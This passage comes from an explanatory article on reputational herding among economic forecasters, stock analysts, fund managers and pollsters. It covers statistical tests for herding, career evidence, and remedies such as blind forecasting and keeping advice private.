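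All of this requires analysts to know their own ability perfectly. Dasgupta and Prat instead gave the fund managers in their model a rough private idea of their ability, and found that managers could not all trade on their signals once the price was extreme enough. They also found that if being right about the asset is better evidence of ability than a manager's own good opinion of herself, trades at such prices carry no information in any equilibrium of the usual kind. When half of managers are able, as in the table of prices, this happens whenever managers judge their own ability correctly less than 64% of the time.

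## How can copying be told apart from honest agreement?

Researchers testing for herding can see what forecasters published and what happened, but not the forecasters' private signals. The simplest test is how closely the forecasts agree. In 2005 Guedj and Bouchaud treated closely clustered forecasts with widely varying errors as a strong sign of herding. Marinovic and colleagues object that honest forecasters with poor evidence produce the same pattern. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of one point around a shared expectation of 2%, and each economist's private evidence is typically wrong by two points. An honest economist gives such evidence a weight of only 20%. Honest forecasts will then typically lie 0.4 points from their average and miss actual growth by 0.9 points, even without any copying.

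Forecasters who speak later should learn from those who spoke earlier. Suppose economists share an expectation of 2%, and each has private evidence that is as reliable as that expectation. One publishes a forecast of 3%, so her colleagues can infer that her evidence pointed to 4%. A second economist's evidence points to 1%. Alone, she would forecast 1.5%, but after reading the first forecast her best estimate is 2.3%. Her forecast has moved more than halfway towards her colleague's, even though she has suppressed none of her own evidence.

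Stock analysts influence each other's forecasts. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, separated that influence from the effect of news that reaches several analysts at once. When a new earnings forecast exceeded another analyst's latest one, the other analyst raised hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. They found no evidence that career concerns pushed analysts towards or away from each other's forecasts.

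### Testing the errors

Forecasters' mistakes are more revealing than their agreement. An honest forecaster has already used everything she knows, including the consensus, so nothing she knew should help predict whether her forecast will prove too high or too low. If she shades her forecast towards the consensus, the outcome will tend to lie beyond it, on the side away from the consensus. If she exaggerates, the outcome will tend to fall short of it. Researchers can look for this by fitting an equation to many forecasts:

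outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − consensus)

Honest forecasts give a b of zero, herding gives a positive b, and anti-herding a negative one.

In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) developed a test that only requires counting forecasts. Their statistic, S, is the average of two shares: the share of forecasts above the consensus that turn out too high, and the share of forecasts below the consensus that turn out too low. S should be 0.5 for honest forecasters because the outcome is as likely to exceed an unbiased forecast as to fall short of it, as Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann explain. Herding pushes S below 0.5, and anti-herding pushes it above.

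The table applies both tests to the economist from earlier sections, who shares everyone else's expectation of 2% growth but has equally reliable evidence pointing to 4%. The last two columns show what a researcher would find after many forecasts made the same way.

| What she does | Her forecast | Chance that it is too high | b | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades to protect her reputation with trusting clients | 2.5% | 24% | 1 | 0.35 |
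| Reports honestly | 3% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerates to win a contest | 3.24% | 63% | −0.19 | 0.57 |

Suppose a researcher collects 100 forecasts above the consensus, of which 62 prove too high, and 100 below it, of which 58 prove too low. S is then 0.60. Honest forecasters would produce an S between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time, so this result points to anti-herding. With only ten forecasts on each side, that range widens to between 0.28 and 0.72, which makes the test unreliable for judging a single forecaster.

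Averaging the two shares protects the test from errors that all analysts share. An unexpected recession might make 70% of the forecasts above the consensus too high but leave only 30% of those below it too low, and S would stay at 0.5. General optimism among analysts cancels out in the same way. The test also allows for analysts who share information and for news that arrives between forecasts.

Bernhardt and colleagues studied professional analysts' earnings forecasts and found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts systematically overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Marinovic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about economists by a different method. They used 1,318 forecasts of American growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004, and estimated that forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 27%, compared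 with the 13% that honest forecasters with evidence of that quality would have given it.

These results count against the idea that forecasters habitually move their forecasts towards the consensus, but they don't explain why forecasters overshoot. Competition for publicity or overconfidence could be the cause. An economist who overestimates the quality of her evidence will give it too much weight even if she has no career to protect.

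The tests also miss some of the herding that the theory predicts. An analyst who repeats the consensus exactly is neither above nor below it, so the count leaves her out. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model with shrewd clients, economists reveal only whether their evidence lies above or below 2%. If those who say "above" all publish 2.6%, the average growth in such cases, b is zero and S is almost exactly 0.5, so they look honest even though they have hidden most of what they know.

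Other tests have found signs of herding. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses, which change the number of analysts who follow a company. In its model, having more forecasters brings forecasts closer together if forecasters gain by agreeing, and spreads them out if they gain by differing. The study finds strong evidence of an incentive to agree. However, a merger can also change which analysts remain, and analysts may want to agree for reasons other than reputation. Jegadeesh and Kim found in 2010 that share prices react more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues consider this consistent with herding, presumably because an analyst who dislikes disagreeing needs strong evidence to do so. But a recommendation far from the consensus would usually contain more news even if every analyst were honest.

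### How a hunch can look like herding

Clements (2018) lists 20 earlier studies of economic and business forecasters in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* Half reported anti-herding and about a third reported herding. Clements then shows that studies can find either result even when forecasters pay no attention to each other.

Suppose everyone's best estimate of next year's growth is 2%, but one economist has a worthless hunch and publishes 2.5%. Growth will still average 2%, so her forecast will usually be too high. In the error tests, a forecast that is above the consensus and overshoots counts as anti-herding. By the next quarter she has forgotten the hunch and publishes 2% again. In a second common test, revising downwards after being above the consensus counts as herding, so the two tests give opposite results for the same hunch.

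Clements calls anything that moves a forecast without making it more accurate "noise". It need not be a hunch. Forecasters may weigh their evidence badly, use different statistical models or have different beliefs about long-run growth. Some may also think it worse to forecast too low than too high. In Clements's model, the error regression gives

b = −N / (N + D)

where N is the variance of the noise and D is the variance of the part of the forecast's distance from the consensus that reflects real information. In the growth example, D is 0.5. If an honest economist's forecasts also contain random noise of about a third of a percentage point, b is −0.19, exactly the figure for an economist who exaggerates to win a contest. The revision test has a formula of the same form, so more noise makes the same forecasters look more like herders on one test and more like anti-herders on the other.

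The estimate from *Business Week* has the same weakness. It treats all the scatter among forecasts as a sign of poor private evidence, which an honest forecaster would largely ignore. Noise therefore lowers the estimate of how much weight honest forecasters would give their private evidence, and makes the actual weight look excessive.

Clements applied the tests separately to about 150 forecasters, using American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013. For inflation, the revision test indicated herding in about 60% of them, while the error regression indicated anti-herding in about half. S was above 0.5 for more than 80%. A further test, which noise does not affect, checks whether the level of an earlier consensus helps predict how a forecaster will revise her forecast, after controlling for her own earlier forecast. It indicated a departure from honesty in relatively few forecasters.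 Clements concludes that the forecasters differed mainly because of noise, or because they did not learn from the consensus, which could have informed them since they never observed the true state of the economy.

This is a good reason to distrust a single positive test. It is weaker evidence that career concerns have no effect, because the forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which does not reveal who made which forecast, so economists have little reputation to protect there. However, Marinovic and colleagues note that many contributors seem to submit forecasts they have already prepared for publication under their own names.

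Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, ran similar tests on forecasts of nine currencies up to the end of 2024. The revision test indicated herding in 86% of cases when they compared each forecast with the same month's consensus, but in only 44% when they used an earlier consensus that forecasters could already have seen. The choice of consensus matters because averaging forty simultaneous forecasts cancels out most individual errors. A forecaster well above that average is probably there partly by mistake, and will tend to move back towards it even without seeing it.

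In the error regression, 51% of the currency cases showed neither herding nor anti-herding, and most of the rest showed anti-herding. Allayioti and Garratt also favour noise as the explanation. The forecasters' record supports this view. At horizons of up to six months, more than 90% of forecasters of each currency did worse than if they had assumed the exchange rate would not change.

### Asking how sure forecasters are

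Forecasters who state a range as well as a number give researchers more to work with. Satopää, Jia and Keppo, in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, model experts who want to be accurate but also close to each other. The weight an expert gives her private evidence is

(1 − r)p / ((1 − r)p + q)

where r is the strength of her wish to agree, p is the precision of her private evidence and q that of public information. A low weight can therefore mean either that she wants to agree or that her evidence is poor. Satopää and colleagues prove that, however many experts there are, single-number forecasts cannot separate the two.

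The ranges experts give with their forecasts can distinguish the two, at least in the model. An honest expert's range depends only on how good her information is. An expert who wants to agree states a wider range, and widens it further when her evidence points far from what the public believes, to avoid looking too sure of an unusual view. With enough experts and several outcomes to forecast, a researcher can work out r from this relationship.

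The method gave mixed results on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters from 1999 to 2019. Satopää and colleagues tested how well it predicted forecasts that had not been used to fit it, and it beat a model with no herding in 45% of 471 sets of forecasts. On a similar American survey, it beat that model in 57% of sets. The method also assumes that all experts have equally good evidence. In practice, someone who knows little about a subject might stray from the consensus and state a wide range without caring what others think.

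### When the early forecasts are better

Several studies of company earnings have found that early forecasts are more informative than late ones. A common explanation is Scharfstein and Stein's theory, in which the first analyst uses her own evidence and the rest copy her. Smirnov and Starkov's *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (2026) gets the same pattern from a model with only one analyst, who has nobody to copy.

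The simplest version has two periods. The analyst knows whether he is an expert or a quack, but observers don't. An expert may learn the answer to a yes-or-no question in the first period or the second, while a quack never learns it. The analyst can make one prediction or stay silent, and observers revise their opinion of him at the end of each period. An expert who learns the answer early could wait, so he will speak at once only if a correct early prediction earns a better reputation than a correct late one. Observers will reward early predictions more only if experts make a larger share of early predictions than of late ones.

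This happens in equilibrium because quacks make a larger share of their predictions late than experts do. A quack who speaks early gives up the good reputation he would have had while he waited, in exchange for a larger prize if he guesses right. He is right only half the time, so speaking early and waiting can be equally attractive to him. An expert who knows the answer is sure of the prize, so he prefers to speak early.

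Suppose half of analysts are experts, an expert who does not yet know the answer has a 50% chance of learning it in each period, and an analyst's rewards rise with the square of the odds that observers give to the analyst being an expert. Early predictions are then right 74.4% of the time and late ones 73.7%. The gap is in the observed direction but very small, so this version of the model probably can't explain a large decline in quality. It also works only if the most admired analysts earn disproportionately more than the rest, since otherwise no analyst who isn't an expert would risk a guess.

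Timing alone therefore cannot establish herding. The content of late predictions is better evidence. Copied predictions would repeat the early ones, whereas quacks in this model guess at random and so would often contradict them.

### Election polls

Polls seem to be an easier case, because we can calculate how much honest polls should differ if they sample voters at random. If two candidates are exactly tied, the lead in a random sample of n voters has a standard deviation of 100/√n percentage points, or 3.5 points for 800 people. Newspapers usually report a margin of error of about ±3 points for such a poll, but that applies to one candidate's share, as the election forecaster Nate Silver points out in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Male Pollsters Shocked, Shocked When a Woman Pollster Discovers Women Voters* (2024). The margin for the lead is about twice as large, because a vote that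 one candidate loses generally goes to the other. A poll of 800 people in a tied race should therefore show a lead of less than 2.5 points only 52% of the time, and a poll of 400 people only 38% of the time.

Silver made this kind of calculation for the 2024 American presidential election, as Hot Air's *Nate Silver Pollsters Are Rigging Their Numbers* (2024) reports. He looked at October polls in the seven swing states and, according to *PollWatch 2024, Part XIV* (2024), concluded that there should have been more outliers. The Hot Air article overstates the case when it says it is statistically impossible for one pollster to produce six or seven polls with the same close result. Seven independent polls of 800 people in tied races would all show leads under 2.5 points about 1% of the time, which is not very surprising when many firms are polling. A large collection of polls is much stronger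 evidence, because about 52 out of 100 such polls should be that close, and 75 would almost never occur by chance.

Poll results can be closer together than chance would explain even if pollsters aren't copying each other. An analysis quoted in Political Wire's *There Should Be a Broader Range of Poll Results* (2024) treated copying as only one possible reason. Another is that many pollsters ask people how they voted in the last presidential election, then weight the sample so that its mix of past voters matches the actual result.

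Weighting by past vote removes much of the random variation assumed in calculating the 52% figure. Suppose the last election was tied, and 95% of each candidate's voters will vote the same way again. Most of the difference between honest polls then comes from reaching too many of one side's past voters, which the weighting corrects. The standard deviation of the lead falls from 3.5 points to 1.5, and 90% of honest polls will show a lead under 2.5 points. If only 90% of voters are loyal, the share of honest polls with a lead that small is 76%. To detect copying, a researcher would have to compare each poll with the variation expected under its own weighting.

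The same question came up before the November 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis that found less variation than expected among polls in 13 of 27 races, including the Senate races in Maine and Texas. The *Post* suggested that weighting by past vote might be a reason, since it can make polls look alike even when they reached different groups of people.

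Polls that agree because of weighting can still mislead, since they share any error in the adjustment. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting found that some people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 no longer say so. A sample can then seem to contain too few Trump voters when it doesn't, and the pollster will give extra weight to those who still say they voted for him. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimate that this makes a typical poll on the congressional vote understate the Democrats' position by one or two points. Averaging more polls that use the same adjustment would not remove that error.

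## Do the careers of analysts, fund managers and economists show it?

If concern for reputation makes people herd, those with the most to lose should stay closest to the consensus. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing beginners with veterans. Employers know little about a beginner, so each decision she makes affects her reputation more than it would a veteran's.

### What gets people dismissed

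Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts also strayed less from the consensus, published later and revised more often, as if waiting to see what others said.

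Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, describe the penalty for standing out more fully. They followed 453 people who had sole charge of an American growth or growth-and-income fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if she lost her fund and, a year later, was managing less money or none. This happened in 15.5% of cases. Some of these managers probably left by choice, but few can have retired, since only 4 of the 98 who disappeared from the data were over 60.

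Young managers are more likely than older ones to be dismissed for poor returns. Returns ten percentage points below average raised the chance of dismissal by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 for one ten years younger.

Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether employers also judged managers on what they had bought. One measure of boldness was how far a manager's mix of industries differed from that of similar funds. Another was how far her fund's unsystematic risk, the part of its ups and downs that the whole market doesn't explain, was from the usual level. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in boldness added to the chance of dismissal, after accounting for returns.

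| Manager | Unusual industries, trailed the market | Unusual industries, beat the market | Unusual risk, trailed the market | Unusual risk, beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | +4.5 | +2.0 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| Aged 45 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

For a 35-year-old fund manager who trailed the market, investing in unusual industries hurt their career about as much as trailing it by another three percentage points. The estimates for managers who beat the market are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

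The estimates for unusual industries fit Scharfstein and Stein's theory, in which a manager does worse by acting differently from her peers, whether she is right or wrong. But weak managers may receive extreme signals more often, so a penalty for boldness does not prove that able managers' errors are correlated.

Employers may also punish boldness for reasons unrelated to ability. A company that sells a growth fund more or less promises its customers a certain kind of investment. Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's flagship Magellan fund, beat 80% of growth funds in 1995 with large holdings of technology shares, and the press criticised him for concentrating on them. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six points and left. The *New York Times* thought that his methods had hurt him more than his returns had. Customers who wanted a fund full of shares could object to the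 cash and bonds however able they thought he was.

The direction of a bold forecast matters for a stock analyst's career. *Analyzing the Analysts*, by Hong and Kubik, studied about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage house, and among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus did better. If an analyst's own employer had helped to sell a company's shares to the public, her career depended less on accuracy and more on optimism, which is the motive behind partisan advice. Measuring only the distance from the consensus doesn't separate optimists from pessimists, so part of the apparent penalty for boldness could be a penalty for pessimism.

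The penalty for boldness may also have shrunk. In a master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts’ Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) studied forecasts by roughly 18,500 American analysts from 1983 to 2013. Bold analysts were again more likely to lose their jobs, after controlling for accuracy and experience, but the effect was weaker after 2003, when American regulators reached a settlement with the largest investment firms over conflicts of interest. Boldness also came to matter more for moving to a larger bank. Marcelino counts every analyst who stops submitting forecasts to the main industry database as having lost their job, including those whose firm stopped submitting forecasts and those who left for better work.

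### Do young managers play safe?

Chevalier and Ellison found that young fund managers behaved more conventionally. Between 1992 and 1995, a manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to that of similar funds and took a level of unsystematic risk about 12% closer to theirs. The difference in how strongly funds moved with the market was of similar size. These effects are modest, and age, fund size, fund type and year together explained only 8–10% of the variation in each measure.

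Young managers also took less unsystematic risk overall, and they could have had reason to do so even if nobody looked at what they bought. For managers under 45, each percentage point by which they trailed the market raised the chance of dismissal by 1.7 points, while each point by which they beat it lowered the chance by only 0.3. If a young manager makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose five points, a loss would raise her chance of dismissal by 8.6 points and a gain would lower it by 1.6, so the bet raises it by 3.5 points on average. Like Holmström's manager, she has a reason to avoid gambles even if she has nobody to copy.

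Her safest course is then to track the market as a whole, which isn't the same as doing what other managers do. If most of them are taking risks, tracking the market makes her unusual. Chevalier and Ellison acknowledge that these two incentives partly conflict. The smaller deviations from other funds are therefore better evidence of herding than the lower risk is.

Earlier studies had found little sign that a fund's good performance lasts. Chevalier and Ellison point out that even if stock-picking ability doesn't exist, dismissals can affect behaviour if investors believe it does. In their data, replacing a manager after poor performance seemed to prevent about half of the resulting withdrawals, although the estimate was imprecise. Companies might therefore dismiss managers to reassure investors, without having learned anything about the managers' ability.

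### Bold analysts and bold economists

If beginners hide good evidence to avoid standing out, the forecasts that do stand out should be unusually well informed. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than others. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage house, and less likely if they covered many industries.

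Clement and Tse call a forecast bold if it lies above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. They classify the rest as "herding". Suppose an analyst has forecast earnings of $2.00 a share, the consensus is $2.20, and fresh news persuades her that $2.10 is the best estimate. Her new forecast counts as herding although she has suppressed nothing. Bold forecasts may therefore be more accurate only because analysts with better evidence revise their forecasts further. Stronger evidence of herding is that analysts' errors were more closely related to their revisions when those revisions were classified as herding. If analysts used all their evidence, their revisions would not predict their errors, so the herding forecasts probably left some evidence out. Slow learning could have the same effect.

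Owen Lamont found a different pattern among economists in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (written in 1995, published in 2002). He used the year-ahead forecasts that *Business Week* printed each December, covering 1971 to 1989. As economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Lamont, who had spent two years at a forecasting firm, thought the economists weren't aiming for accuracy. "What they get paid for is their reputation," he told *The University of Chicago Magazine*, meaning whether they improve the firm's image or bring in clients.

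Other evidence also suggests that bold economists are not especially well informed. A researcher who worked on a study of *Wall Street Journal* forecasts of inflation and interest rates, interviewed in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), recalled that the analyst with the most correct extreme predictions had by far the worst overall record. In the survey that Laster and colleagues used to compare types of employer, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's. Four firms beat the consensus between 1977 and 1986, and ten did between 1987 and 1995, but none did so in both periods. By luck alone, about one firm would have been expected to do so, so even these firms showed no sign of lasting skill.

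A likely reason for the contrast is that stock analysts can learn things about a company that their rivals don't know, while economists mostly study the same public statistics. When forecasters report honestly, bold forecasts reflect strong private evidence and tend to be more accurate. Boldness that comes from exaggeration or random error makes forecasts worse.

Even accurate forecasters may not be reporting what they honestly believe. Suppose an economist's evidence points to 4% growth when everyone expects 2%, and her honest forecast is 3%. If she exaggerates it to 3.24%, her typical error is about 0.75 points, compared with one point for a colleague who has no private evidence and publishes 2%. Bold stock analysts can therefore be more accurate than their colleagues even if they overshoot, and Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts do overshoot.

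Laster and colleagues found that the type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far economists strayed from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. Independent forecasters were bolder but not consistently more optimistic or pessimistic, which would be surprising if they were pushing forecasts that suited their business.

### Reputation or overconfidence?

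Economists may also overshoot because they overrate their own evidence. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that individual forecasters revise their forecasts too far, although the average forecast moves too little. Both can happen when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose growth will be 4%, everyone starts by expecting 2%, and economists' private evidence averages 4%. Each economist should give her own evidence a weight of 50%, but gives it 62%. Each has revised too far given what she knows, yet their average forecast is only 3.24%. It falls short of 4% because each economist still discounts her evidence for possible errors, even though those errors cancel out in the average.

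Broer and Kohlhas found these patterns in the euro area as well as in America, for several economic variables, and among forecasters who do not call themselves professionals. Such forecasters presumably gain less from publicity, so the finding favours overconfidence or some other mistake over competition for attention as the explanation. Career concerns could still play a part, because competition could add to an error that everyone makes.

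A better test would compare forecasts that affect their authors' reputations with forecasts that do not. *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 1997) repeated Lamont's analysis on that survey, which is anonymous, and got results that contradicted his. Stark suggests that a difference in the two surveys' methods could explain both results. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, because a bold forecast brings no publicity if nobody knows who made it. But the surveys also differ in who takes part and when they answer, so the contradiction only suggests that reputation affects forecasts.

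### Does a good reputation free people or restrain them?

Age is a rough substitute for reputation, and studies that measure reputation more directly disagree about its effect. John Graham, in *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999), found that newsletter writers with good reputations were more likely to follow the recommendations of Value Line, a well-known investment research firm, as were writers with less ability. Graham argues that well-regarded writers herd because they have more reputation to protect.

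*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts the opposite. It compares stock analysts who won an award with similarly able runners-up, before and after the award, and reports results broadly consistent with that prediction. Marcelino's thesis supports part of the reasoning, finding that analysts were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance if an annual magazine survey had ranked them among the best.

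Scharfstein and Stein's model can produce either result, depending on whom the expert would contradict. In the worked example where two smart managers always see the same signal, if the second manager imitates the first, the market learns nothing about her and her reputation doesn't change. The table shows what her reputation averages if she disagrees with him.

| The second manager's reputation beforehand | First manager's reputation is 50% | First manager's reputation is 80% |
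|---|---|---|
| 50% | Falls to 33% | Falls to 17% |
| 80% | Falls to 67% | Falls to 44% |

A good reputation reduces her loss from 17 points to 13 when she disagrees with an ordinary colleague. When the colleague is admired, it slightly increases her loss, from 33 points to 36, because the market had thought that both of them were probably smart. Value Line resembles the admired colleague, while the consensus of stock analysts includes many ordinary ones. This could explain why the studies disagree, but her own reputation has only a small effect in the example.

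The range of reputations in each study may matter more. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk-Taking* reports a roughly U-shaped pattern among fund managers. Those far ahead of or far behind their peers departed further from what their peers were doing, while those in the middle took less risk. Managers far ahead could survive a failure, and those far behind probably needed a success to keep their jobs. A study comparing average managers with stars would therefore suggest that reputation makes people bolder, while one comparing struggling managers with average ones would suggest the opposite.

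The award study follows the same analysts before and after their reputations changed, so it avoids a problem with comparing different newsletter writers, who may differ in many ways besides reputation. But an award may also bring an analyst more assistants, or more time with company executives. She would then have better evidence, which would make even an honest analyst with no career concerns bolder.

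### Why else might older people be bolder?

Boldness increased with age or experience among fund managers, stock analysts and the economists in *Business Week*, as Avery and Chevalier predicted. Prendergast and Stole had predicted the reverse. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that Prendergast and Stole's model doesn't fit fund management, because it assumes that young managers already know their own ability. The model also assumes that the market never finds out who was right, but investors can look up a fund's returns every month. We can therefore learn little from these findings about careers in which nobody checks who was right.

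A difference between young and old people also does not show that anyone changed. Suppose half of new economists are able and typically forecast 0.9 points from the consensus, while the other half are weak and typically forecast 0.45 points from it. Each forecasts honestly and in the same way every year. If employers dismiss 5% of the able and 10% of the weak each year, 63% of those who remain after ten years will be able, and the average distance from the consensus will have grown by 9%. Chevalier and Ellison found gaps of 11–12% between people ten years apart in age, so this kind of selection could produce differences of about the right size.

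Dismissals can also have the opposite effect, making veterans look less bold than beginners. If employers dismiss bold beginners more often, as Hong and colleagues found, the survivors will be more cautious than the people who started. *Examining Financial Analyst Herding Behavior in Collectivistic versus Individualistic Countries* cites earlier research that found that analysts who tolerate risk better herd less, so the age pattern also depends on whether people who are bold by temperament stay in the profession.

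Growing ability plausibly explains the stock analysts' record. Someone who has followed a company for ten years knows more about it, and an honest analyst with better evidence will depart further from the consensus and be right more often. Growing ability does not explain the record of Lamont's economists, who became less accurate with age. Declining ability alone doesn't explain it either, because an honest economist who knew her evidence had become less reliable would move closer to the consensus. Older economists must therefore have been overestimating how reliable their evidence was, adding random error to their forecasts or exaggerating on purpose.

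People's jobs also change as they age. Lamont also found, according to Laster and colleagues, that economists whose firms bear their own names tend to make unconventional forecasts. An economist who leaves an industrial corporation at 50 to set up such a firm moves from the type of employer with the most conventional forecasts to the type with the boldest. Her forecasts might change because she now has to attract clients, a career concern unrelated to having learned how able she is. Similarly, a brokerage house might let its senior analysts concentrate on a single industry, and Clement and Tse found that analysts who cover fewer industries are bolder. A fund company might give its most experienced managers the funds it sells as unconventional.

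## Which rules bring out what experts know?

People who rely on experts can change the conditions that tempt those experts to hide what they know. They can keep the experts from seeing each other's answers, limit what outsiders see of their work, or base their pay on something other than reputation.

### Keeping forecasts blind

The simplest remedy for copying is to collect everyone's answers before sharing any of them. In the worked example of Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second manager invested despite her bad signal because contradicting her colleague would have hurt her reputation. If she must instead decide before she knows what the first manager did, her bad signal makes it more likely both that the project will fail and that the first manager has a bad signal too. If the market expects honesty, her reputation will average 50% if she follows her signal and 36% if she goes against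 it, so she follows it.

Blind reporting makes much less difference for the stock analyst in the opening example. Everybody already shares an expectation of 80%, so she will move her estimate towards it whether or not she can see her colleagues' latest estimates.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested blind reporting on Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings. About a third of the users studied were financial professionals, and many of the others were students. Before giving a forecast, users could open a page that showed everyone else's forecasts and the current average, and the site recorded who did. People who had looked were individually more accurate. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for each of about 2,100 earnings announcements, the average from people who hadn't looked was more accurate 59% of the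 time.

People who chose to look may have differed from those who didn't, so in 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors but still showed them the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within a day of it by someone who could see the other users' forecasts. They kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 such pairs.

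Seeing the page reduced a person's error by about 0.2 cents a share. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the forecasts made after seeing the page in 62 of the 103 cases. If the two averages were equally accurate, the blind average would do at least that well about one time in forty.

In the pilot for this experiment, which covered 13 announcements, the blind users could revise their forecasts right after making them. The blind average beat the revised average ten times, lost twice and tied once. But nine of the ten wins were by half a cent or less, and one of the losses was by three cents, so the two averages had practically the same error overall. The results convinced Estimize to make every user's first forecast blind from November 2015. Over the next year its average beat the Wall Street average 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies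 before the experiment.

A model in Da and Huang's 2015 draft of *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* shows how seeing earlier forecasts can make each forecast more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose ten people forecast a company's earnings in turn, and each has independent evidence that is typically wrong by 10 cents. If they can't see each other's forecasts, they publish what their own evidence indicates. If they can, everyone after the first publishes a figure halfway between her own evidence and the average of the earlier forecasts. The squared error of the group's average always equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the group's average. This gives the following figures in squared cents.

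| | Members' squared error | Members' squared distance from the average | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind forecasts | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Forecasts halfway to the earlier ones | 41.7 | 24.2 | 17.5 |

A typical member's error falls from 10 cents to 6.5, but the error of the average rises from 3.2 cents to 4.2. The members now share many of their mistakes, so averaging cancels out less of the error. The first person's evidence makes up 35% of the final average instead of 10%, and would still make up 29% if everyone combined the earlier evidence perfectly. In that case, though, a reader could use the last forecast instead of the average, and it would be as accurate as the blind average.

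Nobody in this model is protecting a reputation, and Estimize's users may not have been either. Da and Huang's estimates imply that even users who had looked at the page, though they learned from each other, gave their own evidence about 18% more weight than would have made their forecasts most accurate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that blind forecasts make better averages, but it doesn't show that blind forecasting prevents reputational herding.

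Blind forecasting also has drawbacks. A client who reads only one forecast gets a slightly worse one, and a forecaster whose pay depends on her own accuracy has a reason to resist the rule. Experts can't correct each other's mistakes before they answer. Estimize reduced these problems by having people forecast blind first, then letting them see the other forecasts and revise their own.

### Keeping advice private

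Sometimes an expert needs to know what the previous one said. A surgeon giving a second opinion, for example, usually knows what the first surgeon advised. Bag and Sharma (2019), in *Sequential Expert Advice*, consider hiding the advice from the public instead. In their model, two experts who care about their reputations advise a decision maker in turn, and the second hears the first one's recommendation. Each expert knows her own ability, and everyone eventually learns which decision was right. They find that decisions are better if the public sees only what the decision maker chose, not who recommended it.

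Suppose two options are equally likely to be the better one. Half of experts are able, with signals that are right 90% of the time, and the other half have signals that are right 60% of the time. The first expert follows her signal and is right 75% of the time. If the public sees only the decision, both experts will look able when it proves right, so the second expert wants it to be right. She contradicts the first only if her signal disagrees and she knows she is able. The decision maker can therefore trust her when she disagrees, and makes the right choice 82.5% of the time.

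If the public sees each recommendation, later experts can look able by contradicting the first. Weak experts whose signals disagree with the first expert's now contradict her about two-thirds of the time. The decision maker can no longer tell whether dissent is well founded, and makes the right choice only about 78% of the time. *Secret Sequential Advice* (Bag and Sharma, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, adds that secrecy sometimes brings out everything experts know if they can also state how good their evidence is or revise their advice after hearing each other.

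Visser and Swank had reached the opposite conclusion about committees in 2007. Bag and Sharma trace the difference to whether the public learns if a decision was right. In Visser and Swank's model, the public doesn't find out, so it judges members by whether they agreed to go ahead with a project. Behind closed doors, members have a reason to approve even a bad project, because approval hides their disagreement and makes them look competent, but it can't hide the disagreement if the public sees it.

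Secrecy also makes it harder to tell which experts are able. In the example, both experts end with a reputation of 55% after a good decision and 29% after a bad one, whichever of them was responsible.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, gave economists an unusual chance to study how publicity affects what experts say. The committee's staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to future meetings. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".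 Researchers could compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they knew that anyone might read it.

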